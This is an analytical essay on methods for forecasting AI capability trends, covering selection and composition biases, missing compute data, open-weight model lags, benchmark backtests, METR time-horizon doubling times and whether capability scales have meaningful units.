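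In the 1970s, the economist Barry Chiswick compared immigrants in the United States who had arrived at different times. Recent arrivals earned much less than earlier ones, and immigrants seemed to earn more than similar native-born workers after 10 to 15 years. Economists widely concluded that immigrants' pay rises quickly as they adapt to the American labour market.

George Borjas checked this against two censuses in *The Impact of Assimilation on the Earnings of Immigrants* (1984), a working paper whose published version appeared in 1985 as *Assimilation, Changes in Cohort Quality, and the Earnings of Immigrants*. In the 1980 census, white men who had arrived in 1965–69 earned 7.0% more than comparable men who had arrived in 1975–79. A forecaster would therefore expect ten years in the country to raise a newcomer's pay by 7.0%, apart from the effect of getting older. But when Borjas compared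 the 1965–69 arrivals with themselves ten years earlier, their pay had grown by only about 0.6% after inflation. The calculation splits the gap into two parts:

gap between groups at one date = growth within the earlier group + difference between the groups when each was new

The last term was 6.4%. Newcomers in 1970 had simply earned more than similar newcomers did in 1980.

A weak labour market in the 1970s could also have held back the pay of the 1965–69 arrivals, so Borjas repeated the comparison relative to native-born workers. For Mexican men who arrived in 1965–69, the cross-section predicted a relative gain of about 32% over ten years, but the actual gain was 18.8%. Among white immigrants, the cross-section didn't overstate growth for two of the three arrival groups once Borjas compared them with natives.

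*Assimilation of Immigrants in the U.S. Labor Market* disputes the size of the problem. It finds that ten years in the country raised a typical immigrant's earning capacity by over 20%, about as much as the cross-section predicts. Newcomers earned less than their predecessors, but largely because more of them came from lower-earning ethnic groups. If so, a forecaster who compares immigrants of the same origin avoids most of the error.

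Neither comparison fully accounts for people who leave. Borjas cites an estimate that 18% of those who immigrated in the 1960s had left by 1970. If the least successful were the most likely to leave, the earlier arrivals still in the census were unusually successful. Something similar could happen with AI developers. Those that have survived since 2020 may have models that score much higher than those of recent start-ups, but many weaker developers from 2020 have stopped releasing models, so the gap is a poor forecast of how much a start-up will improve in six years.

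In studies of the business cycle, changes in the workforce had the opposite effect and hid a fall in wages during recessions. Average real wages in the United States hardly fell, but Solon, Barsky and Parker (1994), in *Measuring the Cyclicality of Real Wages*, followed individual workers and found that their wages fell considerably. Cline, Rich and Tracy (2026), in *How Important Are Composition Effects for Aggregate Wage Growth?*, give the estimates. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, men's real wages fell by 1.40% relative to trend and women's by 0.53%. The average for men and women, weighted by their shares of earnings, fell by 1.16%, while the official average fell by only 0.60%.

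Solon and his co-authors attributed the difference to who keeps working in a recession. For example, if ten workers earn $30 an hour and ten earn $10, the average is $20. If a recession cuts every wage by 2% and one of the low-paid workers loses their job, the average among the remaining 19 rises to $20.12, even though each of them earns less.

It is hard to guess in advance which way the choice of models will change a trend. In a similar case from economics, *Real Wages over the Business Cycle* (Barsky and Solon, 1989) describes an earlier suspicion that changes in who was employed made average wages look *more* sensitive to recessions, because high-wage industries such as construction lose a larger share of their jobs.

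*Composition, Selection, and Aggregate Real Wage Growth* (Daly and Hobijn, 2016) supported the composition explanation with 35 years of survey data, but Cline and colleagues dispute it. They point out that the official average gives more weight to high earners, whose wages vary less over the business cycle. When they measured the cycle by how far unemployment was from its normal level, workers entering and leaving employment explained only 5% of the difference between the official average and individual wages from 1984 to 2022. When they used the change in unemployment, as Solon and his co-authors had, composition explained all of it.

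### A flat average when every developer improves

Suppose that developers A, B and C each release one large model a year. Their models score 130, 120 and 110 in year 0, and each developer's score rises by 6 points a year. From year 1, new developers enter with small models. These score 24 points less than the average large model of the same year, so they also improve by 6 points a year.

| Year | Large models | Small models | Average of all models | Record |
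|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, averaging 120 | None | 120 | 130 |
| 1 | 3, averaging 126 | 1, scoring 102 | 120 | 136 |
| 2 | 3, averaging 132 | 3, scoring 108 | 120 | 142 |
| 3 | 3, averaging 138 | 9, scoring 114 | 120 | 148 |

The average stays at 120 because each year's entrants lower it as much as the existing developers raise it. The median falls from 120 to 114. A forecaster who saw only these two figures might conclude that progress had stopped, even though every developer beat its previous model every year.

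Following the same developers from year to year gives the correct 6 points. A regression that includes compute also gives 6 points, provided the small models score lower only because developers trained them with less compute. If the new developers also have worse methods, the regression also needs a separate constant for each developer.

How models are weighted also affects the trend, as weighting did in the dispute about wages. An average over models gives a developer with ten releases ten times the weight of a developer with one. If a developer of weak models starts releasing each of them in ten sizes, the average falls even if no developer has entered or left.

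### What each selection rule measures

Forecasters rarely use a plain average of all models. The common alternatives avoid some composition effects but introduce others.

| Models included | What the trend follows | What can move it without better models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | The typical release | A change in the share of small models |
| Record-setting models | The best score so far | More models tested, so more lucky scores |
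| Open-weight models | What anyone can download | A leading developer starts or stops publishing its models' parameters |
| Leaderboard submissions | What people chose to enter | More private attempts before each entry |
| Upper quantile at each level of compute | What good recipes get out of that compute | More weak models in the sample |

The record score is the natural choice for a question about the frontier, and small models cannot pull it down. But luck affects test scores, and lucky models are more likely to set records. If chance moves the scores of equally good models by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 will score about 3 points above its true level on average, and the best of 100 about 5. A constant error would raise the trend line without changing its slope, but the slope becomes too steep if evaluators test a larger number of closely matched models each year.

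A line through record-setting models also reflects only the days when the best score rose. The 13 models in Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models set a record about once every seven weeks. At 14 points a year, each record raises the best score by about 2 points. Between records the best score stays flat while the line keeps rising, so on an average day the best score is about 1 point below the line. This gap hardly matters for a forecast several years ahead, but it could decide a bet on the best model's score on a given date.

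Choosing models by their capability does more harm when a forecaster wants the slope for compute. Suppose three models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP have capabilities of 3, 4 and 5, and three trained with 10²⁵ FLOP have capabilities of 4, 5 and 6. The average rises from 4 to 5, so the slope is 1 per tenfold increase in compute. If the forecaster keeps only models with a capability of at least 5, the average rises from 5 to 5.5, and the slope falls to 0.5. A model trained with little compute can reach that threshold only if its recipe is unusually good, so the selection makes the effect of compute look smaller than it is.

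Open-weight models are convenient for research because outsiders can run them and usually know how much compute their developers used. Their trend helps predict what a small company or a criminal will be able to run without a developer's permission. It is less useful for forecasting the frontier because it depends on business decisions about what to publish. If the developer of the best open model stopped publishing weights, the open-weight trend would stall while that developer's own models kept improving.

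On a leaderboard, the trend also depends on which models people choose to submit. A popular new base model can shift the trend by itself if many people enter their own versions of it, as they did on the leaderboard that Mertens and colleagues used. Submitters can also test several versions privately and enter only the best one, which again favors models that scored well partly by luck.

An upper quantile, such as the 90th percentile, is less sensitive to one lucky model than a record is, but it depends on how many weak models are in the sample. If 90 weaker models are added to a sample of ten good ones, the 90th percentile falls from close to the best of the ten to close to the worst of them. Some researchers therefore estimate the quantile separately at each level of compute, so that small models are compared only with one another. Even then, the quantile describes what the better developers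 achieve at each level, and their methods may differ between levels.

### Compute figures missing for the leading models

A forecaster who has settled on a rule still needs a compute figure for every selected model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence as it stood on 12 August 2026. The sample has 62 AI systems, of which 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight. Costa found estimates of training compute for 43 of them. All 19 missing figures belong to closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. METR had measured time horizons for 26 systems, all of them closed, so only seven systems had both figures:

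| | Compute and horizon | Compute only | Horizon only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Whitfill and colleagues had to measure the Llama models' time horizons themselves. Costa fitted a line to the seven systems that had figures for both time horizon and compute, but did not treat the line as showing the effect of compute alone. The systems come from a limited period and from different developers, so their methods and data also differ.

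Costa chose the systems partly because they were useful for linking compute to capability, so the percentages do not describe all AI models. A random sample could have contained more or fewer gaps. The pattern in the sample arises because companies that sell access to leading models have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, while anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model.

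Missing figures would do little harm if they were missing at random. If developers withheld figures only for models above a certain amount of compute, and the true relation were a straight line, the slope would still be unbiased, but the forecaster would have a narrower range of data and would have to extrapolate further.

The slope is biased if, among models with equal compute, the more capable ones are more likely to lack a compute figure. In the example with six models, suppose the compute figures are missing for every model with a capability of 5 or more. That leaves two models at 10²⁴ FLOP, with capabilities of 3 and 4, and one at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a capability of 4. The averages are 3.5 and 4, so the slope is again 0.5 instead of 1. Because only the least capable model remains at 10²⁵ FLOP, a forecaster would conclude that compute helps less than it does.

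Missing figures can also make the estimated slope more accurate. If closed developers have both better methods and more compute, a regression that includes all models but no developer constants overestimates the slope. Leaving out the closed models removes some of that error. The resulting estimate may be good for open-weight models, but the forecaster has to assume that it also holds for the leading closed ones.

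The estimated trend is distorted when more models are missing from the sample in later years. If closed models scored 8 points more than open ones at equal compute, and fell from half of the usable sample in 2023 to none of it in 2026, the sample's average score would drop by 4 points for this reason alone. A regression on compute and date would then underestimate the progress shared by open and closed models over those three years by about 4 points. A missing model can also distort a comparison between two dates. For example, Mertens and colleagues measured 5,000-fold growth in compute from a starting point well below GPT-4.

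Analysts can fill the gaps with estimates, but guessing a model's compute from its score adds little, because the guess will always put the model near the existing trend line. Independent clues, such as the number of chips a developer owns, are better but imprecise. Suppose one model scores 10 points more than another and probably took between 3 and 30 times as much compute to train. The slope between them could then be from about 7 to 21 points per tenfold increase in compute.

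The audit also found a change in scale between the old and new versions of METR's task set. Among the seven systems with time horizons under both versions, differences on a logarithmic scale were 1.21 times as large under the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a change that had counted as one doubling would count as 1.21 doublings. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, which accounts for most of the drop to 131 days when METR switched versions. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% increase in these differences would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

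### Turning a gap into months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cybersecurity lag of six to seven months as of 16 October, about twice as long as Kimi's.

The two estimates do not show that open models halved their lag in seven weeks, because they used different indexes and assessed different models. Raschka used an index of general capability, and Epoch AI used an index of cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's estimate is for GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

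Cybersecurity is also not always the subject in which open models are furthest behind. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, assessed the earlier GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, but that its cybersecurity capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that recent open models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

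The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may optimise them more for the public tests, in which case the private tests give the better estimate. The two sets of tests may also cover different skills.

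Even on one index, a gap in points can suggest a different lag from the one measured in months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the ECI. At the frontier's trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. One possible reason for the difference is that the frontier advances in jumps. Suppose closed models reach 150 in January and 157 in July. An open model that scores 150 in August is seven months behind. If it scored 151 instead, a difference well within the index's error, it would be only one month behind, because no closed model reached 151 before July.

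The measured lag also depends on which release date an analyst uses. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot offered the model online on 23 October and promised to release its parameters by 4 November. Using the online launch date makes the lag up to 12 days shorter than using the date the parameters are released.

Using a lag as a forecast assumes that the follower's scores will rise as fast as the leader's did. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower gains 10, and the gap is 7 points. The follower is six months behind on the leader's trend, but at its own rate it will need 8.4 months to reach the leader's present score. A year later, the gap will be 11 points, or 9.4 months on the leader's trend.

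Companies that are catching up often make progress differently from the leaders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is true, Z.ai's pace while catching up would be a poor guide to its pace afterwards.

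Z.ai said that GLM-5.3, announced in August, used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Rapid gains from post-training are weak evidence of how fast Z.ai could match a closed model whose advantage comes from a much larger pretraining run.

Extending a trend in the lag also assumes that the leaders will keep releasing models at the same pace. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* examined how long open models had taken to catch up and predicted a frontier open model for that date. The prediction looked plausible in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google, which Willison lists at 53. But Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, and on 3 December Raschka found the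 best open model three months behind.

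## How well have fitted curves predicted later models?

A single missed date is weak evidence against a forecasting method. A backtest, in which a researcher fits a curve to models released before some date and compares its predictions with the results of later models, is more informative. Errors were mostly small in backtests that covered a few months and stayed within a range of compute that developers had already tried. Forecasts of the frontier over longer periods have done worse, mainly because the pace of progress changed. Since 2024, most forecasts that simply extended a trend have been too low.

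### A curve tested one quarter later

Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran the largest test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They estimated the score a developer can reach with a given amount of training compute if it handles the later stages of training well. They used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and evaluated another 2,400 open-weight models themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against log compute, placed so that 98% of the models with a given amount of compute score below it. On these curves, the attainable score with 10²⁴ FLOP is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

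Among base models, one with more compute often scores lower than one with less. The curve for the best fine-tuned models is more regular, which makes it a good candidate for forecasting.

For the backtest, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: everything up to June 2024, then each of the next three quarters. They fitted a curve to one period and tested it on the next. Their main measure, coverage error, is the share of later models that score below the curve, minus the intended 98%. If 96% score below it, the coverage error is −2 percentage points, and twice as many models as expected score above it.

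The error stayed within 2 points on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR. Too many newer models beat the curve from the earliest period on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

Keeping the coverage error within 2 points is easier than it sounds. At most 100% of models can score below a curve, so the error can't exceed +2 points, and even a curve far above every later model would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated a loss that depends on how far each score lies from the curve. Averaged over the six benchmarks, this loss was 21% higher on later models than on the models used for the fit. Replacing the curve with a single number that ignored compute raised the loss on later models by another 26%. Using compute clearly improved the predictions, but predictions that ignored it were not terrible over three months.

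The test was also much easier than forecasting the frontier. Each test period lasted one quarter, and Zhang and colleagues tested only compute levels that occurred in both periods. A forecaster predicting next year's best model usually has to extend the curve to more compute than anyone has used.

Their own evaluations allow a longer check because they include models released up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. On most tasks, the leaderboard curves stayed above the best new scores. The main exception was MATH Level 5. Where the curves stayed above the scores, they were not too low, but they could have been too high.

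### Small shifts that add up

Over the full span of the data, from 2022 to early 2026, the picture looks far less stable. Zhang and colleagues estimated the attainable score of a model with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of that span. They also estimated the effect of size, measured as the rise in log-odds per unit of log parameters:

| Benchmark | Attainable score, earliest | Attainable score, latest | Effect of size, earliest | Effect of size, latest |
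|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 0.25 | 0.76 |

MMLU-Pro was one of the four benchmarks with a stable curve, yet its attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model more than tripled. This is partly because slow drift barely changes the coverage error. The attainable score rose 37 points over about 15 quarters, or about 2.5 points a quarter. If scores of models with equal compute are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising every score by 2.5 points increases the share of models above the old curve from 2% to 3.6%. The coverage error is then −1.6 points, which is small enough for the curve to pass. The curve could therefore pass every quarter for almost four years while the attainable score rose by 37 points.

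Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in training compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, but training it on 13 trillion takes about 10²⁴. At that level of compute, the curve for MMLU-Pro allows scores of up to 56%. Developers could therefore have raised small models' scores from 15% to 52% largely by training them on more data, without any change in the relation between compute and score.

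That explanation does not work for mathematics. A score of 94% is 40 points above the curve at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the curve must have moved, probably because of practice material and training in reasoning. The curve for MATH Level 5 moved mainly at the high-compute end, which is consistent with the largest gains coming from small models with very long training.

On MMLU-Pro, the earliest data showed no benefit from a larger model, probably because even the best early models were only a little better than guessing. A forecaster who relied on those models alone would have concluded that size did not matter on this test, and would have been wrong as soon as scores began to climb.

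### Holding back the models with the most compute

An older backtest with the opposite design, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), covered 36 models from 11 architectures, with compute ranging over five orders of magnitude. It fitted S-shaped curves to the models with less compute and predicted the scores of those with more. It adjusted compute for models whose balance of parameters and data was inefficient.

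When curves were extended one tenfold step beyond the fitted range, they predicted overall scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-Bench with a mean absolute error of 6 percentage points. Longer extrapolations had larger errors. Single tasks were harder to predict because some abilities appear suddenly. The error was below 10% for over half of the tasks but much larger for some others. Curves fitted only to weak models also did poorly at predicting the steep part that came next.

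Epoch AI held back models by compute in its backtest, and a model with more compute is not necessarily newer. The error of 6 points over one tenfold step therefore supports extending the line across models of similar age. It is much weaker evidence that the line will still hold after the roughly 17 months of better methods that pass while the frontier covers that step. In the panel equation from earlier, the backtest checks the slope for compute but not the growth of the year constant.

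### Is compute or date the better predictor?

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared forecasting methods using 38 models with scores on six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

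Some methods predicted a benchmark score straight from compute or date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, then converted it into a score. One such measure was the main component of the models' results on several benchmarks, as in Ruan and colleagues' work. The other was a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Pimpale and colleagues measured errors only on frontier models:

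| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error from compute (points) | Typical error from date (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main component of benchmark results | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Date predicted better than compute in both two-step methods, and the best method overall used date. Across all models, compute predicted better, with a typical error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for date.

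This reversal is to be expected, given the difference between cross-sections and time series. Companies release small and large models in the same month, so across all models, release date predicts score poorly. At the frontier, however, later models use both more compute and better methods, and a line fitted to compute misses part of what better methods add. Pimpale and colleagues make a similar point about Ruan and colleagues' method. They expect a forecast from one family's compute line to be too low because it leaves out algorithmic advances between families.

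The evidence is weak, though. Few of the 38 models were on the frontier, some test periods lasted only two months, and the direct method slightly favoured compute. The two columns also cover partly different models, because a frontier model is one that no earlier model had beaten when date is the input, but one that no model with less compute had beaten when compute is the input. A two-point gap between typical errors could easily be due to chance.

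When Pimpale and colleagues already knew the later models' capability measures, these were better predictors than compute or date. The main component gave a typical error of 6.8 points. But like Ruan and colleagues' method, this needs test scores that nobody has for future models.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast three agent benchmarks. They made separate forecasts for a simple setup, with a few basic tools and at most 50 messages, and for the best setup that anyone had published:

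| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple setup | Forecast for January 2026, best setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | None |

The forecast for the best setup on SWE-bench Verified was too high. The curve passed 87% in January and 90% around March 2026, so it must have been in the high 70s in August 2025. According to a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the best score that month was 75%. In November, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with a forecast of about 85% for that month. These errors are modest for a forecast made almost a year earlier, when the best public score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62%.

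The same comment gives a less accurate forecast. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% by the end of August, 10 points above the actual score.

Pimpale and colleagues worried that their forecasts would be too low, because they had fitted almost all the forecasts to models from before the switch to reasoning models. But SWE-bench scores turned out lower than forecast. One possible reason is that their method assumed a maximum score of 100%. Some benchmarks contain faulty tasks that no model can pass, and an S-shaped curve with too high a ceiling will overestimate scores as they approach the real maximum.

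The other forecasts are harder to check. Developers have usually worked on the setup behind the scores they publish, so those scores cannot confirm or refute a forecast for a simple setup. The RE-Bench forecast relied on runs in which METR had put little effort into the setup. It was also hard to prove wrong because its 95% interval for when models would score 1, which matches human experts, ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

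### Trends that became steeper

The Epoch Capabilities Index can follow the frontier for longer than any single test. Ho and colleagues tested how well its trend up to the start of September 2024 would have predicted the following year. They chose that date, just before OpenAI released o1, as close to the worst case. The forecast would have been slightly too low, because every model that set a record afterward was a reasoning model.

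The slope of the frontier nearly doubled at an estimated break in April 2024. A forecast that kept the earlier slope would have been 0.34 units too low after one year at the new pace, or about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The break is less certain than it looks from the two slopes. Ho and colleagues designed their method to detect an acceleration of at least twofold, and the measured ratio was 1.95. On simulated data without any acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The estimated break also came five months before o1, so reasoning models can't fully explain it unless the date is wrong, which it may well be, given how few models set records.

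Long forecasts depend heavily on the choice of slope. Replacing the average slope of 0.55 units a year with the newer slope of 0.69 would add 0.4 units to Ho and colleagues' three-year forecast for October 2028. By their conversion to time horizons, models in 2028 would complete tasks almost five times as long as in the original forecast.

Even the newer slope has recently been too low. In November 2026 the record was 174 ECI points, about 6 points above Epoch AI's line through the records up to June. That was still inside the interval for 1 January 2027, but the frontier had passed the central estimate for that date, 170, more than a month early.

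METR's time horizons have followed a similar course. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. At that rate, the longest horizon nine months later would have been about two and a half hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes, nearly twice as long. However, its 95% interval ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours, so this one result could not rule out the old trend.

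According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 revision, METR's original report had already mentioned a possible speed-up, with a doubling every three to five months since 2024, but had only six models to support it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

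METR (2026) revised the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 because its estimates for individual models changed. It had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the fitted line steeper.

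After the revision, a forecaster could choose between three doubling times. Starting from a horizon of five hours in November 2025, they lead to very different forecasts for one year later:

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

METR could not have used the same tasks to find out which was right. In a May 2026 notice on its page of current results, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. Only 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest.

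In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose 24, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below 40. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice what the long-run trend gave for that date. Reaching 24 hours would take only one more doubling, with ten months of the year left. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but noted that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

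Expecting an acceleration did not guarantee a better forecast. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, possibly reaching an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. A commenter on tdo's thread read a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability off *AI 2027*'s curve for the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues later put that year's figure at 20 to 30 minutes.

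METR's latest revision, from November 2026, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse at tasks that need judgment. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend has therefore continued on tasks with checkable answers, though its rate has changed.

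### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Even a correct forecast of the time horizon would not show how long a task AI can do in an ordinary job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% reliability with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam's estimates from ECI scores and METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

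A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with a doubling time of 131 days, real work would be nearly two years behind the benchmark if it followed the same trend with a lag. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did, so the lag was increasing.

Some of the gap may come from the conversion, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from the ECI. But a large gap is unsurprising, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas work inside a company depends on context and other people. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

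The level of the benchmark horizon is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis left the doubling time almost unchanged, but he found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. At a doubling every 131 days, that would move the date of any milestone by about five months. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Even the doubling time could be wrong if METR happened to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

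### Does a straight line need real units?

All these trends use a scale on which past progress looks roughly like a straight line. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that none of these scales has units in which equal steps mean equal gains in capability. A pupil who gets six out of ten questions right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but is not 50% better. Similarly, benchmark scores can rank AI models without measuring how far apart they are in capability.

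The ECI is designed to measure those distances by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Lewis considers this assumption doubtful. Without it, the index would give little more than a ranking, which has no meaningful slope.

Measuring time horizons in hours, a real unit, does not avoid the problem, because capability may not be proportional to hours. If it were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes by METR's corrected figures) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which few people would accept. On a logarithmic scale, the step was only 1.3 doublings. Lewis suggests that the logarithm of the horizon may be closer to capability, because the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Exponential growth in the horizon could then reflect steady growth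 in ability.

The share of METR's tasks that a model completes supports this reading, as it has risen by about 6 percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* makes the related criticism that, because METR assumes an S-shaped relation between a task's length and a model's chance of success, accuracy on one group of tasks is enough to reproduce the exponential trend.

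Lewis also offers a different explanation for the 2024 acceleration. METR's shortest tasks are single software actions, while most of the others require many steps. If a model's chance of completing each step improves from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on one-step tasks but by 25 on ten-step tasks, from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would therefore look like a speed-up once models could do the short tasks and further gains had to come from the long ones. The trend steepened at about that point, after models had completed roughly a quarter of the tasks.

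Something similar could have happened to the ECI. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. They also separate models more sharply, with slopes about one and a half times as steep as those of older benchmarks. If Lewis is right, both accelerations come from a change in the tests, so neither confirms the other. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose tasks did not change in this way, shows no acceleration. Lewis presents the change in tests as a possible explanation that fits the data but is not proven by them.

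On models left out of the fit, Ho and colleagues' combined scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. This is some evidence that the scale is more than an arbitrary ranking, and it makes the scale useful for predicting horizons. However, the scale and the time horizon could still share the same distortion.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 far better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR could not properly test an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because its early part looks exponential and small changes in the data would give very different ceilings.

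Forecasters can predict a measured quantity without units of capability. Suppose the horizon is 1 hour in one year, 4 hours in the next and 16 hours in the third. Progress accelerated if it is measured in hours, with gains of 3 and then 12, but was steady if it is measured in doublings, with two each time. A forecaster can predict next year's horizon without settling whether progress accelerated. A straight line through the logarithms fits all three points exactly and gives 64 hours, while the best straight line through the hours misses every point and gives 22. Next year's measurement will show which forecast was closer, provided the evaluators can still measure horizons that long.

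Lewis's objection is stronger against comparisons of slopes. The rough same-recipe slope of 15 ECI points for Llama 2 came from models that scored around 100, whereas the over-time slope of 20 points is for a frontier at 137 and above. Comparing them assumes that a point means the same at both levels. If newer benchmarks stretched the upper part of the scale, some of the difference between the slopes would come from that stretching rather than from compute or algorithms.

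## What happens to the forecasts if compute growth slows?

Most trends in AI progress over time are based on years in which the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. Such a trend can fit past data closely and still give wrong forecasts when compute growth changes, because time itself did not improve the models. Whitfill and colleagues expect progress to slow in proportion to compute growth. Others think AI systems will soon do so much of AI research that progress could speed up without more compute.

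Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated from past data reflects the policies of the time and can change when policy changes. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might have hoped to keep unemployment down by permanently accepting more inflation. But once people expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The relation might have held if no government had acted on it. AI developers would also respond to a compute shortage, for instance by moving staff to work on efficiency, so even an equation that includes compute could change in a slowdown.

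### Better algorithms need experiments

The theory of Whitfill and colleagues starts from the slope of 0.454 that they estimated from the Llama and Qwen families:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the yearly rise in the natural logarithm, so compute that increases 4.5-fold a year has a growth of 1.50. Researchers find better algorithms largely by training test models, so slower compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too, and a forecaster can't account for it by reducing only the first term in the brackets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce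 a released model.

Whitfill and colleagues describe the effect of experiments with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

yearly improvement in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × experimental compute^λ

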